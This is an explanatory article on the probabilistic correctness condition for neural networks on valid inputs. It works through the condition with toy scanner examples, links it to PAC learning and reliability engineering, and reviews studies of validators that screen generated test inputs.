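# Probabilistic Correctness of Neural Networks on Valid Inputs

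## What does the condition say?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers collect examples of inputs with the outputs they want, and a training program adjusts the parameters until the function reproduces the examples well. They then use the function on new inputs. Networks built this way read handwriting, transcribe speech and look for signs of cancer in scans. Because nobody writes the network's rules by hand, it is not obvious what would make it correct. One common standard is probabilistic. It requires the network to return the right output with probability at least 1 − ε on an input of the kind its developers had in mind, where ε (epsilon) is a small number such as 0.01.

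*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2021) states this standard as a formula. The paper is about software testing and appeared in the technical track of ICSE 2021, a software engineering conference. Most of it concerns test tools that produce invalid inputs, and the formula takes up part of one sentence. Reading the formula requires knowing what a trained network is, what a specification is, and how programmers test ordinary code against a specification.

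### Networks, labels and test sets

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes a network as a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of weights A, adds a list of constants b, and applies a fixed function f to the result, returning f(Ax + b). This output becomes the input of the next layer. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. A common choice for f is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

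One of Bollig's example networks takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its first layer computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), and its second layer adds the first two results and subtracts the third. The last two terms combine to give x₂, so the network returns max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. Trained networks tend to look like another of Bollig's examples, which has the same shape but weights like 0.33 and 1.13. It is much harder to tell what this network computes. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93, each close to the larger input but not equal to it.

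A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into categories. It usually outputs one number per category, and the category with the largest number is its answer. A standard dataset for training classifiers is MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has a label, a recorded answer from 0 to 9. As Dola (2023) explains in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, a training program repeatedly picks an example, measures how far the network's output is from the label, and changes the parameters accordingly. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and N stands for the resulting function.

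The test set consists of labelled examples that were not used in training. LeNet-1, a small network with 7,206 parameters that Dola, Dwyer and Soffa used, gave the labelled digit on 98.66% of the MNIST test images, making 134 errors. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) report in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that current methods reach about 99.87%, or some 13 errors. A score on the training images would be much less informative. Kästner (2025) points out in *Machine Learning in Production* that a model with enough freedom can memorise its training examples like a lookup table and still fail on inputs that differ only slightly from them.

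According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a test score can be used to estimate performance on unseen inputs if the test data are independent of the network, are drawn independently from the same distribution, and are numerous enough. Two draws are independent when knowing the first gives no information about the second. Rows in a data file can easily fail to be independent. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the example of twenty adjacent stretches of an EEG, a recording of brain activity. They come from a single person, so they cannot count as twenty examples of unseen people.

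### Testing a program against a specification

A specification defines what the output should be for each input. Kästner's example is the function `next_date`, which takes a year, a month and a day and returns the following day in the Gregorian calendar. Its specification also requires the function to raise an error if the three numbers do not form a date, as with 30 February.

A programmer tests a function that returns the next day's date by picking inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected dates. For example, 28 February 2020 should give 29 February, and 28 February 1900 should give 1 March, because 1900 was not a leap year. If an output doesn't match, either the test is wrong or the function has a bug. Nobody would accept a function that is right for only 99 percent of dates. Developers may decide that a bug is too expensive to fix, but Kästner would still call it a bug.

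Dola and her co-authors write all this in symbols. An input is a list of n numbers (for an MNIST image, the brightness of its 784 pixels) and an output is a list of m numbers. The specification S assigns every possible input either an output or an error symbol, e. The valid inputs, which form the set V, are those that should get a proper output. All other inputs are invalid, and S assigns e to each. A program C passes a set of tests T if C(t) = S(t) for every t in T. Typically, C first checks whether the input is valid, then either computes the answer or returns the error.

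A network has no such fork. N performs the same kind of arithmetic on any list of n numbers, whether they encode a seven, a picture of a shoe or random noise. Its outputs are lists of m numbers, and usually none of them plays the part of e. Given a shoe, a digit classifier returns a digit. Developers could train a network to recognise invalid inputs, but Dola and colleagues note that this is uncommon, and that even then nothing in the network's structure would keep the checking apart from the computing. (They suggest, as future work, putting a separate validator in front of the network.)

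### The formula, symbol by symbol

The condition for a network reads:

Pr(N(i) = S(i) | i ∈ V) ≥ 1 − ε

Given that i is a valid input, the probability that the network's output on i equals the specified output is at least one minus epsilon.

The letter i stands for an input, and Pr for a probability over inputs. Most trained models are deterministic in use, as Kästner notes, so they give the same output for the same input every time, and the only randomness is in which input arrives. A deterministic classifier with a 1% error rate gets certain images wrong every time, and those images make up 1% of the ones it receives. The left-hand side therefore has no value until someone specifies the input distribution, which is how likely each valid input is. Dola and colleagues use V for both the distribution and the set, but it is clearer to keep V for the set alone.

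The equals sign suits classifiers, whose outputs are categories, but it is too strict for numerical outputs. If the specification for Bollig's second network is "return the larger number", the network fails it on all three inputs quoted above. If S instead accepts anything within 0.25 of the larger number, the network meets it on all three. S(i) is then a set of acceptable outputs, and N(i) = S(i) is shorthand for "N(i) is in that set".

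The vertical bar means "given that", so the probability covers only valid inputs. This is important for a function that cannot return an error.

The remaining term is ε, which Dola and colleagues call the desired error. A network's error rate is the probability that N and S disagree on a valid input, and the condition holds exactly when this rate is at most ε. The mathematics does not fix ε, and a suitable value depends on the application. Kästner remarks that an accuracy of 99 percent may be exceptionally good for cancer prognosis and terrible for avoiding aircraft collisions.

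The condition is broader than the test of a program, and more lenient. That test covers only the inputs in T, and a program fails it after a single disagreement. The condition covers every input in V, including those nobody will ever test, and allows disagreement on a share of them.

Dola and colleagues call the specification S "possibly unavailable", although the inequality contains S. The condition can be true even if nobody can write S down, but one cannot always check it by evaluating both sides. The 2023 dissertation repeats the formula and elsewhere refers to an "unknown target function", which suggests that the function exists but nobody has it. Dola and colleagues also write that a network meeting the condition is "expected to generalize" to the valid inputs, meaning that it should carry over what it learned from its training examples. It is unclear from this sentence whether the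 inequality defines generalising or only gives grounds for expecting it.

### An example small enough to check

Suppose a scanner reads one digit from a form as a 5 by 5 grid of black or white pixels. There are 2²⁵, or 33,554,432, such grids. Suppose that only eight of them are valid, that we know how often each occurs, and that S is the digit the writer meant.

| Valid image | Probability | S(i) | N(i) |
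|---|---|---|---|
| 1, single stroke | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 with a base line | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| 7, plain | 0.25 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 with a crossbar | 0.12 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 with a short top stroke | 0.03 | 7 | 1 |
| 4, open at the top | 0.06 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, slanted | 0.03 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, closed at the top | 0.01 | 4 | 9 |

N and S differ on two images, the 7 with a short top stroke and the closed 4. The error rate is the sum of their probabilities, 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04, so the left-hand side of the condition is 0.96. The network meets the condition for ε = 0.05, which requires at least 0.95, but not for ε = 0.01, which requires at least 0.99.

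The condition depends on how often the network is wrong, which can differ from the share of valid images it gets wrong. This network gets a quarter of the valid images wrong, but those images come up only 4% of the time. If its only mistake had been on the single-stroke 1, it would have been wrong 40% of the time, though on only an eighth of the images.

Now suppose one scan in five is blank. A blank grid is invalid, so S assigns it e, but the network returns a digit. Over all scans, N and S agree with probability 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.768. Dividing this by the probability that a scan is valid, 0.8, as the condition does, gives 0.96 again. The network's output on the blank grid and the other 33,554,423 invalid grids doesn't affect whether it meets the condition.

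### Why a probability at all

A stricter condition would require N(i) = S(i) on every valid input, as with `next_date`. No one expects this of most networks, because training fits a function to a finite number of examples, and a pattern that holds in the examples may fail elsewhere. Developers accept that risk because they have no alternative. To prove an animal classifier correct, Bollig observes, someone would have to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could do that would probably not need the network. Kästner argues that a model should not be rejected for a single wrong prediction, but judged by how often it makes mistakes and how they are distributed. Kästner would also drop the word "correct" for models and ask instead whether they fit their purpose. That advice is sound where no specification exists even in principle, but in the scanner example S is definite,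 so "correct with probability 0.96" has a clear meaning.

Some networks agree with their specification on every valid input. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of small networks directly from plain-language specifications, with no examples and no training. They certified 12 of 15 such networks on every input of a stated domain. One network checks card numbers with the Luhn checksum and is correct on all 10¹⁶ sixteen-digit strings, so its error rate is zero for any input distribution. Another gives the day of the week for a date. The model first wrote one constant as 4 instead of 5, which put every date off by a day. With that constant corrected, the network is exact for all dates from 1600 to 2399. Outside those years it still returns a weekday without warning, whereas `next_date` would raise an error for an input its specification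 excludes. Writing these networks required having the rule in advance, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that an ordinary program is simpler for a standalone rule.

Applying the formula requires the valid inputs V with their probabilities, the specification S, and a way to establish that the inequality holds. For the scanner, the table gave the inputs, their probabilities and the specification, and adding two of its rows established the inequality, but no such table exists for ordinary handwriting.

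## What does it mean for a network to generalise to valid inputs?

Dola and colleagues use the letter V in their formula for both the set of valid inputs and the probabilities of those inputs. The two need separate letters, because a network's error rate on the same set of inputs can vary greatly with how probable each input is.

### One set of inputs, two error rates

Suppose a second office installs the same scanner with the same network. Its customers write the same eight images, but in different proportions. The 7 with a short top stroke makes up 20% of their digits, the closed 4 makes up 15%, and the other six images make up the remaining 65%. The network still misreads the same two images, so its error rate is 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35, compared with 0.04 at the first office. It therefore meets the condition for ε = 0.05 only at the first office, although V, S and N are the same at both.

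Weighting all eight images equally gives an error rate of 2/8 = 0.25, but the set alone does not favour this choice of weights over any other. For some sets, such as all pairs of real numbers, no equal weighting exists. Moving probability between the six images that the network reads correctly and the two that it misreads can produce any error rate from 0 to 1. The weights make no difference only if a network is right on every valid input, like the card-number checker in *Spec2Weights*, or wrong on every one.

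*Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) argues that the "true generalization error" is not uniquely defined, because many different distributions could have produced the same finite training sample. This conflates an undefined error rate with an unknown one. The error rate is undefined only until someone specifies the distribution, for example as the digits that will arrive at the second office next year. It then has a single value, even if nobody knows it.

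It therefore helps to give the input distribution its own symbol, D. This distribution assigns probability only to members of V, and developers usually have to estimate it from collected data. Learning theorists already include the distribution in their notation. For example, Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, writes the error of a learned function h on a target f as error_D(h, f).

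### Where the equals sign fails

Numerical outputs need a tolerance, τ (tau). All three sample outputs of Bollig's second network are acceptable with τ = 0.25, but one would be wrong with τ = 0.2. The tolerance is therefore part of the specification, and someone has to choose it based on how the output will be used.

An average of the errors cannot replace the error rate. Developers often evaluate networks with numerical outputs by the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared errors. A network that is always off by 0.1 has a mean squared error of 0.01, and so does a network that is exact on 99% of inputs and off by 1 on the rest. With a tolerance of 0.25, the error rate is zero for the first network and 1% for the second. In general, a mean squared error of 0.01 guarantees only that at most 16% of outputs (0.01 divided by 0.25²) are off by more than 0.25.

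Equality also fails when a question has several right answers. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, mention theorems with many valid proofs and chess positions with several winning moves. They let the target assign a set of correct answers to each input. The learned function still returns one answer, which is correct if it is in the set. These sets can be very large. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, point out that the correct solutions to a mathematical olympiad problem include every variation in approach, wording, spacing and punctuation. Hanneke and colleagues also allow the target to be undefined on some inputs, provided the data never include those inputs. This is simpler than having S return an error symbol on invalid inputs, because S doesn't have to assign them anything.

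Networks that choose their outputs at random raise a third difficulty. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier as a function that assigns each input a probability for each label. If the program then takes the most probable label, it always gives the same output for the same input. If it instead draws a label according to the probabilities, N(i) is no longer a single output, and N(i) = S(i) is neither true nor false until the label is drawn.

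Suppose the scanner at the first office reads the short-topped 7 correctly with probability 0.6 and the closed 4 with probability 0.5, and always reads everything else correctly. Its error rate is then 0.03 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.017. This is an average over both the images that arrive and the network's random draws, which is also how Joshi and colleagues define the accuracy of a predictor that answers at random.

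### The repaired condition

With these changes the condition becomes:

Pr(o ∈ S(i)) ≥ 1 − ε, where i is a random input from D and o is the network's output on i

A network generalises to valid inputs if, when a valid input i is drawn from the input distribution D, the network's output o belongs to the set of acceptable outputs S(i) with probability at least 1 − ε. This probability is over the draw of i and any randomness in the network.

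Dola and colleagues' formula is the special case in which each S(i) has one member and the network always gives the same output for the same input. For a numerical output, S(i) contains all numbers within τ of the specified one. The vertical bar is unnecessary here because D gives no probability to invalid inputs. If invalid inputs arrive in use, as the blank scans did, D describes only the remaining inputs.

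S(i) must contain at least one output, because no network could be right on an input with no acceptable outputs. It must also exclude at least one output. If every output were acceptable on every input, any network would meet the condition, even for ε = 0. The strength of a claim that a network meets the condition therefore depends on the specification.

### Two meanings of "generalise"

When people say that a network generalises, they may mean that its error rate on new inputs is low, or that its generalisation gap is small, so it does about as well on new inputs as on its training data. The following two networks show how much these meanings can differ.

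| Network | Error on training data | Error rate on new inputs | Generalisation gap | Meets the condition for ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | none | no |
| B | 0% | 3% | 3 percentage points | yes |

Network A has no gap between its error rates on training examples and new inputs, but it is wrong on almost a third of its inputs. It is easy to make a network like this. For example, a scanner network that answered "1" to every grid would be wrong half the time at the first office, and about half the time on any representative training data from there. Network B does have a gap, because it memorised its examples perfectly and does slightly worse on new inputs, but it is the better network to install.

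Published definitions differ in the same way. *Representation Gap* (2026) defines "generalization error" as the loss averaged over the input distribution, which would be 30% for A and 3% for B. *Tight Generalization Error Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-convex Learning* (2025) uses the same term for the training loss minus the expected loss, averaged over possible training samples. If A and B were typical of the networks their training programs produce, this would be zero for A and minus 3 percentage points for B. A network with a generalisation error of zero is therefore perfect under the first definition but may be poor under the second.

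Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science*, define the generalisation gap as the difference between the error on the whole distribution and the error on the training data. They warn against equating it with test error minus training error, since a test only estimates the error on the distribution. For example, a test of network B on 1,000 images might well find 37 errors, giving an estimated gap of 3.7 points when the true gap is 3. Reusing test data, or testing on data from another distribution, can distort the estimate further.

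The inequality of Dola and colleagues bounds the error rate and does not include the training error, so in their sense B generalises but A does not. The two meanings are related because the error rate equals the training error plus the gap. A low training error therefore gives a low error rate only when the gap is also small, and theorists can sometimes bound the gap in advance.

The meaning of "expected to generalize" also depends on D. If D is the distribution of inputs that the network will receive in use, satisfying the inequality is the same as generalising to those inputs, so generalisation is not a further expectation. If D is instead the distribution behind the training data, the inequality covers new inputs of that kind, and the further claim that the result carries over to other inputs needs its own evidence.

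### Probably approximately correct learning

The condition resembles the one in probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the framework Valiant introduced in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Valiant asked which classes of rules a machine can learn from examples in a feasible number of steps. In the modern version, which Servedio sets out, a learning algorithm receives random labelled examples and returns a function h. The function is approximately correct if its error rate is at most ε. The algorithm must return such a function with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ (delta) is another small number.

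The numbers ε and δ allow for different kinds of failure. Some inputs are so rare that an algorithm may never see an example of them, so it cannot be guaranteed to get every input right, and ε allows for these errors. The probability δ allows for training samples that are unrepresentative by chance. For example, an algorithm that happened to receive a thousand pictures of the same digit could not learn to read the others.

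Valiant set both failure allowances to 1/h, using a single parameter h, and remarked that two independent parameters would be more precise. His example is an urn that contains marbles of k types in unknown proportions. Someone draws marbles at random and notes their types. Valiant proved that 2h(k + ln h) draws are enough to meet both allowances. For ten types and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws. With a probability of more than 99%, the types drawn by then account for at least 99% of the marbles in the urn. Here ε is the 1% of marbles whose types may be missing, and δ is the 1% limit on the chance of a worse result.

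His full definition was stricter than the modern one in some respects. The learned program could miss a few positive cases but could never wrongly answer "yes", although he described how to relax this requirement. In both versions, the algorithm must succeed for every rule in the class and every input distribution.

The condition for a network is much narrower. It concerns a single network, a single specification and a single distribution, and it contains no δ. Suppose a training program satisfies the PAC definition with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, and a developer runs it on 1,000 independent training samples. On average, at least 950 of the resulting networks will have an error rate of at most 5%. Whether a particular trained network meets the condition is a fixed fact, though the developer doesn't know which networks fail.

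A δ appears again when someone tries to show that a particular network meets the bound, for example by testing it on randomly chosen inputs. The test sample can also be unrepresentative by chance, and δ is then the risk that the procedure approves a network it should have rejected. Zhao and colleagues, in their 2020 framework, make the same distinction between "uncertainty in the world", which the failure probability describes, and an assessor's uncertainty about whether a claimed bound is true. A statement such as "the error rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence" expresses both kinds of uncertainty.

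Allowing several right answers per input keeps the condition a trained network must meet as simple as before, but it can make training a network to meet it much harder. Training data usually include only one correct answer for each input. Hanneke and colleagues construct a problem with three possible answers in which this makes learning impossible. Either answer 1 is always acceptable, together with 2 or 3 depending on the input, or 2 and 3 are always acceptable and 1 never is. Seeing the complete set of right answers for one input is enough to tell which case holds, and the network can then be right on every input by always giving the same answer. If the examples never include answer 1, no number of them is enough to tell the two cases apart.

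In other cases learning remains possible but takes many more examples. For some classes, the number needed grows roughly as 1/ε when the learner sees every right answer to each input, and as (1/ε)^ℓ when it sees only one, where ℓ is the largest number of right answers to any input. Ignoring constants, with ε = 0.05 and ℓ = 3, the learner needs 20 examples in the first case and 8,000 in the second.

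### The same quantity under other names

Statisticians define the error rate as a special case of risk. Risk is the average over the distribution of a loss function L, which assigns a penalty to each pair of correct and predicted outputs. The 0-1 loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Because this loss is always 0 or 1, its average is the probability that it equals 1, so the risk under this loss, or 0-1 risk, is the error rate. To allow a tolerance τ, the loss can be defined as 0 when the prediction is within τ of the correct number and 1 otherwise.

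Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, proves this identity for classifiers with two categories. He writes the risk as a sum over all pairs of an input x and a correct output y, multiplying the probability of each pair by 1 if the network is wrong and by 0 if it is right. Whether the network is wrong depends on x alone, so summing over y first leaves the total probability of the inputs that the network gets wrong. For the scanner at the first office, this total is 0.03 + 0.01.

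The proof assumes that each input has one fixed correct output, which may not hold. Suppose that a third of the people who produce the short-topped grid meant to write a 1. The grid makes up 3% of all digits, so a network does best by answering 7, which is wrong on 1% of all digits. Statisticians call this unavoidable error the Bayes error, and no network that receives only the grid can meet the condition for a smaller ε. Counting both 1 and 7 as correct would remove this from the measured error, but the forms would still contain wrong digits. Hanneke and colleagues handle such cases by drawing the set of correct answers at random together with the input.

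Reliability engineers reached the same quantity from the study of safety equipment. The emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant does nothing until something demands it, so engineers measure its probability of failure on demand. For a classifier, each input is a demand. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define the probability of misclassification per random input as an integral:

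λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx, taken over all inputs x

Here I(x) is 1 if the network misclassifies x and 0 otherwise, and Op is the operational profile, which gives the probability density of each input in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use the same integral and note that a sum replaces it when the inputs are discrete. Dong and colleagues also interpret λ as the share of inputs that the network would misclassify in an endless sequence of independently chosen inputs.

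This integral covers all inputs, valid or not, so λ equals the valid-input error rate only if the operational profile gives no weight to invalid inputs. In the example where one scan in five is blank, λ would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.232 if every digit returned for a blank counted as a misclassification, but the valid-input error rate would still be 0.04.

The reliability view can also be used to choose ε. Pai considers a system that warns the pilots of a taxiing aircraft about No Entry signs. A safety analysis allows it to miss a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. The system examines 12 camera images and reports a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them, so it misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more. If the network fails on each image independently with probability p, the chance of a miss is the sum of C(12, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ for k from 7 to 12, where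 C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The chance of a miss reaches 0.0002 when p is about 0.124. Pai therefore requires an error rate of at most 0.124 on images that contain a sign.

Such a lenient ε depends heavily on the assumption that errors on different images are independent. Successive images of one sign look alike, so a network that fails on one is likely to fail on the next. If all 12 images were practically identical, a network with this error rate would miss about one sign in eight. The error rate measures the share of wrong answers, but not whether they come in runs.

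### Invalid inputs, reasons and single cases

The repaired condition still places no requirement on what a network returns for invalid inputs, such as the blank scans, or on how it arrives at its answers. A program that looked up the eight grids in a stored list would have an error rate of zero, and so would one that measured the strokes. Because the condition only compares outputs with the specification, it gives no reason to prefer either program, although an engineer who expected new handwriting styles would prefer the one that measured the strokes.

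The bound does not apply to single inputs either. The scanner at the first office is right 96% of the time, but a customer who always closes the top of the 4 will have it read as a 9 every time. The probability that the network is right also depends on which digit it returns. It is always right when it returns a 7 or a 4, right about 94% of the time (0.50/0.53) when it returns a 1, and always wrong when it returns a 9.

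## Which inputs are valid, and how likely is each one?

Without a table like the scanner's, testers need a rule to decide whether an image belongs to V. They use at least four rules, whose results differ often enough to change a network's error rate.

### Four definitions of validity

Dola and colleagues count an image as valid if it has a high enough density under the distribution that the training images come from. Density is the counterpart of probability for inputs that vary continuously. A low density suggests that the network had few similar examples to learn from, so there is little reason to expect a right answer.

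*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines an input as valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it one of the domain's labels. A picture of a car is therefore invalid for a classifier of animals. A valid input need not be realistic, since a heavily edited picture of a dog may look quite unreal and still obviously show a dog.

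Aviation engineers instead write the conditions down as an operational design domain, a term also used by developers of automated vehicles. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, asks applicants to list the parameters that describe the network's inputs, with a range for each. For a camera, these might include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. Some parameters, such as the weather, need a description in words, and the range of one may depend on the value of another. The domain can be narrower than the conditions in which the whole system has to work. For example, developers may leave out weather in which the network performs too poorly, and V then depends partly on what the network can do.

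The remaining definition is the operational profile, under which every input that arrives in use counts.

The scanner example shows how these definitions differ. Suppose the scanner's written conditions require one digit in dark ink on white paper, and a density rule rejects any kind of image that makes up less than 2% of the training data.

| Image | Dense enough in the training data | A person can label it | Within the written conditions | Occurs in use |
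|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, plain | yes | yes | yes | often |
| 4, closed at the top | no | yes | yes | rarely |
| Blank scan | no | no | no | one scan in five |
| White 7 on a black ground | no | yes | no | never |

Human judgement and written conditions each give a set of inputs without probabilities. An operational design domain may include fog, for instance, without specifying how often it occurs. The operational profile has the probabilities, but it includes blank scans, so testers have to combine it with a rule that defines V.

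Density can be used to define both the set of valid inputs and their probabilities, but the probabilities are those of the training data, which may differ from those in use, and a cut-off on density removes some inputs only because they are rare. If the scanner's cut-off were 5% instead of 2%, it would remove the slanted 4, the short-topped 7 and the closed 4, which make up 7% of the digits at the first office and include both images that the network misreads. The error rate on the remaining images would fall from 4% to zero without any change to the network.

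### How a validator works

The density of an image is unknown, so Dola and colleagues estimate it with a second network, a variational autoencoder. It has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a latent code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code. Training adjusts both parts so that the rebuilt images resemble the originals and the codes follow a simple bell-shaped distribution. The autoencoder learns from the same images as the classifier under test, but without their labels.

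To check a new image, the validator goes through these steps:

1. The encoder turns the image into a distribution over latent codes, and the program draws a code from it.
2. The decoder turns the code into a mean and a standard deviation for every pixel.
3. The program calculates how probable the original pixels are under these means and standard deviations. The result is the reconstruction probability.
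4. The validator accepts the image if this number reaches a threshold, and otherwise rejects it.

A pixel one standard deviation from its mean has 61% of the maximum density, and a pixel three standard deviations away has about 1%. The reconstruction probability combines all the pixels, so an image that the autoencoder reconstructs badly in many places gets an extremely low value.

The threshold comes from a second dataset that represents invalid inputs. Its images must be the same size as the valid ones but show different things. Dola and colleagues paired MNIST's handwritten digits with Fashion-MNIST's small grey pictures of clothes, and SVHN's colour photographs of house numbers with CIFAR-10's small photographs of animals and vehicles. They calculated reconstruction probabilities for the valid and invalid images, tried a range of thresholds, and kept the one with the highest F-measure.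 The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of rejected images that are invalid) and recall (the share of invalid images that the validator rejects).

The resulting validator wrongly rejected 0.3% of the MNIST test images and wrongly accepted 1.42% of the clothes. It was less accurate on house numbers, rejecting 2.4% of the valid images and accepting 6.19% of the animals and vehicles. These figures show that it can tell digits from unrelated objects, but testers need it to judge digits that a program has altered, which is harder.

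SelfOracle, another validator that Riccio and Tonella examined, doesn't need a dataset of invalid inputs. It measures how much the rebuilt image differs from the original, fits a curve to these errors on the training data, and sets the threshold where the curve predicts a chosen rate of false alarms, which Riccio and Tonella set at 0.01%. Developers can also run a validator while a network is in use, but these studies use validators only to screen tests.

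### Invalid tests and coverage

Dola and colleagues built their validator to check test generators. Some of these programs work from written requirements, but most start from a labelled image, the seed, and alter it until the network under test gives a different answer. DeepXplore changes the lighting, covers part of the image with a small patch, or alters random squares. DLFuzz adds faint noise. DeepConcolic uses a method from program testing that combines actual runs with symbolic reasoning. None of the three checks whether the altered image is still valid.

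The experiment covered eight networks, four for MNIST and four for house numbers. On average, the validator rejected 42% of the generated tests, but the rate varied widely. It rejected every DeepConcolic test. On the MNIST networks, it rejected more than 90% of the images that DeepXplore had partly covered and less than 1% of those with altered squares. For DLFuzz, the rate was between 36% and 46% on three of the MNIST networks and below 1% on the fourth.

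Invalid tests waste the time of developers who look through failures. They can also distort coverage, which testers use to decide whether they have tested enough. For ordinary programs, coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run. For networks, neuron coverage measures the share of neurons whose output exceeds a set level on at least one test. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 89 papers in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. They describe the assumption behind using coverage, which is that tests that exercise more of a network's behaviour are more likely to uncover errors.

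In an ordinary program, invalid inputs mostly run the code that checks inputs and reports errors, so they add little coverage elsewhere. A network has no separate part for this, so invalid inputs can raise its coverage. On LeNet-1, which has 52 neurons, DeepXplore's valid tests activated 20 neurons and its invalid tests activated 29. Across all eight networks, three generators and four coverage measures, Dola and colleagues found that invalid tests covered at least as much as valid ones in 72% of comparisons. This figure is somewhat inflated because a third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests, so its invalid tests could not score lower. Without DeepConcolic the share is about 60%, including some ties at zero. Even so, choosing tests for coverage does not keep out invalid images.

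Dola and colleagues then added the reconstruction probability to DeepXplore's objective, so that the search favoured images the autoencoder could rebuild. The modified search produced 5.6 times as many valid tests for the MNIST networks and 1.6 times as many for the house-number networks. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. However, the same autoencoder was used to guide the search and to check validity, and a different model might have rejected many of these tests.

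Dola and colleagues repeated the screening with PixelCNN++, a generative model that calculates a density directly, to see how much the choice of model matters. PixelCNN++ and the autoencoder both separated digits from clothes with an F-measure of 0.99. But PixelCNN++ rejected all of DLFuzz's MNIST tests, including those for the network on which the autoencoder had rejected less than 1%. On house numbers, it rejected more than 60% of DLFuzz's tests, compared with 9% to 20% for the autoencoder. It rejected fewer of DeepXplore's tests than the autoencoder did. Good results on the calibration data therefore do not establish which altered images are valid, and the 42% depends on the validator used as much as on the generators.

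### Comparing validators with people

Riccio and Tonella checked validators against human judgement. They ran five test generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change an image's pixels, while the other three change a compressed or simplified description of the image. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal numbers of a generative model, and DeepJanus turns a digit into a line drawing and moves the drawing's control points. The networks under test classified MNIST digits, house numbers, and ImageNet photographs, which fall into 1,000 classes. Each generator produced 100 tests for each of the two digit tasks. All except DeepJanus, which lacked a suitable description for photographs, also produced 20 tests for ImageNet.

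The 220 assessors came from a crowdsourcing platform. Two of them looked at each image and either labeled it or marked it as not belonging to the task. Riccio and Tonella discarded images on which the two disagreed about validity, then compared the assessors' judgments of the rest with those of two validators, SelfOracle and one by Dola and colleagues. The validators agreed with the assessors 78% of the time.

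That is less impressive than it sounds, because people accepted most of the images. Averaged over the generators, they judged 96% of the MNIST tests valid, 81% of the house numbers and about 88% of the ImageNet pictures. A program that accepted everything would have matched them about 88% of the time. On ImageNet both validators did accept everything, so their 87% agreement is the share of images that people accepted. People agreed with each other on 70 ImageNet pictures and rejected six of them, all of which the validators accepted.

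The worst results came from DeepXplore's handwritten digits. People judged 75 of these images valid and 18 invalid. The validator of Dola and colleagues rejected 65 of the 75 valid images and accepted all 18 invalid ones. Riccio and Tonella attribute the wrong rejections to the background, which is completely black in MNIST. People can still read a digit with a little grey noise behind it, but the noise is unlike anything in the training data. DeepXplore's lighting changes had made some of the invalid images almost entirely white or black. An autoencoder can probably reconstruct a nearly uniform image quite well, even though it contains no digit.

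People and the validators disagreed in a similar way about house numbers generated by DeepJanus, which turned colour photographs into black-and-white outlines. People still recognised a house number in 61 of the 100 outlines, but the validators between them accepted only one.

On ImageNet the difficulty was the variety of the training data. An autoencoder trained on such varied photographs learns edges, textures and patches of colour that it can combine to rebuild almost any picture. Some of Sinvad's images combined such pieces but showed no recognisable object. Riccio and Tonella also had trouble finding an invalid dataset that was different enough. They used photographs of celebrities' faces, but the autoencoder rebuilt many of these well, so no threshold properly separated the valid and invalid sets.

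Human judgement also has limits. The two assessors agreed on only half of Sinvad's ImageNet pictures and about three quarters of the house numbers. The images they disagreed on were discarded, and these are presumably the borderline cases, where any definition of validity is hardest to apply. The range of seeds was also narrow, with only fives for the digit tasks and only pizzas for ImageNet.

### Valid images with the wrong label

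A generated image can be valid and still give a false test result. No specification gives the correct label for an altered image, so generators reuse the label of its seed. If a generator changes a 5 so much that it becomes a 1, a network that outputs "1" is correct, but the test records an error.

Riccio and Tonella therefore asked people which digit they saw. People judged 90% of Sinvad's house-number images valid, but only 9% of those valid images still showed the original digit. Sinvad kept only images on which the network's answer differed from the seed's label, so all of its tests looked like errors, but fewer than one in ten were. Across all five generators, an average of 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label.

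This happens because Sinvad changes a generative model's latent code, where small steps can gradually turn one digit into another while every image along the way may look like a real house number. Changes to pixels are cruder but tend to preserve the digit. DLFuzz, which adds faint noise, preserved the label in 99% of valid MNIST images, compared with 58% for Sinvad.

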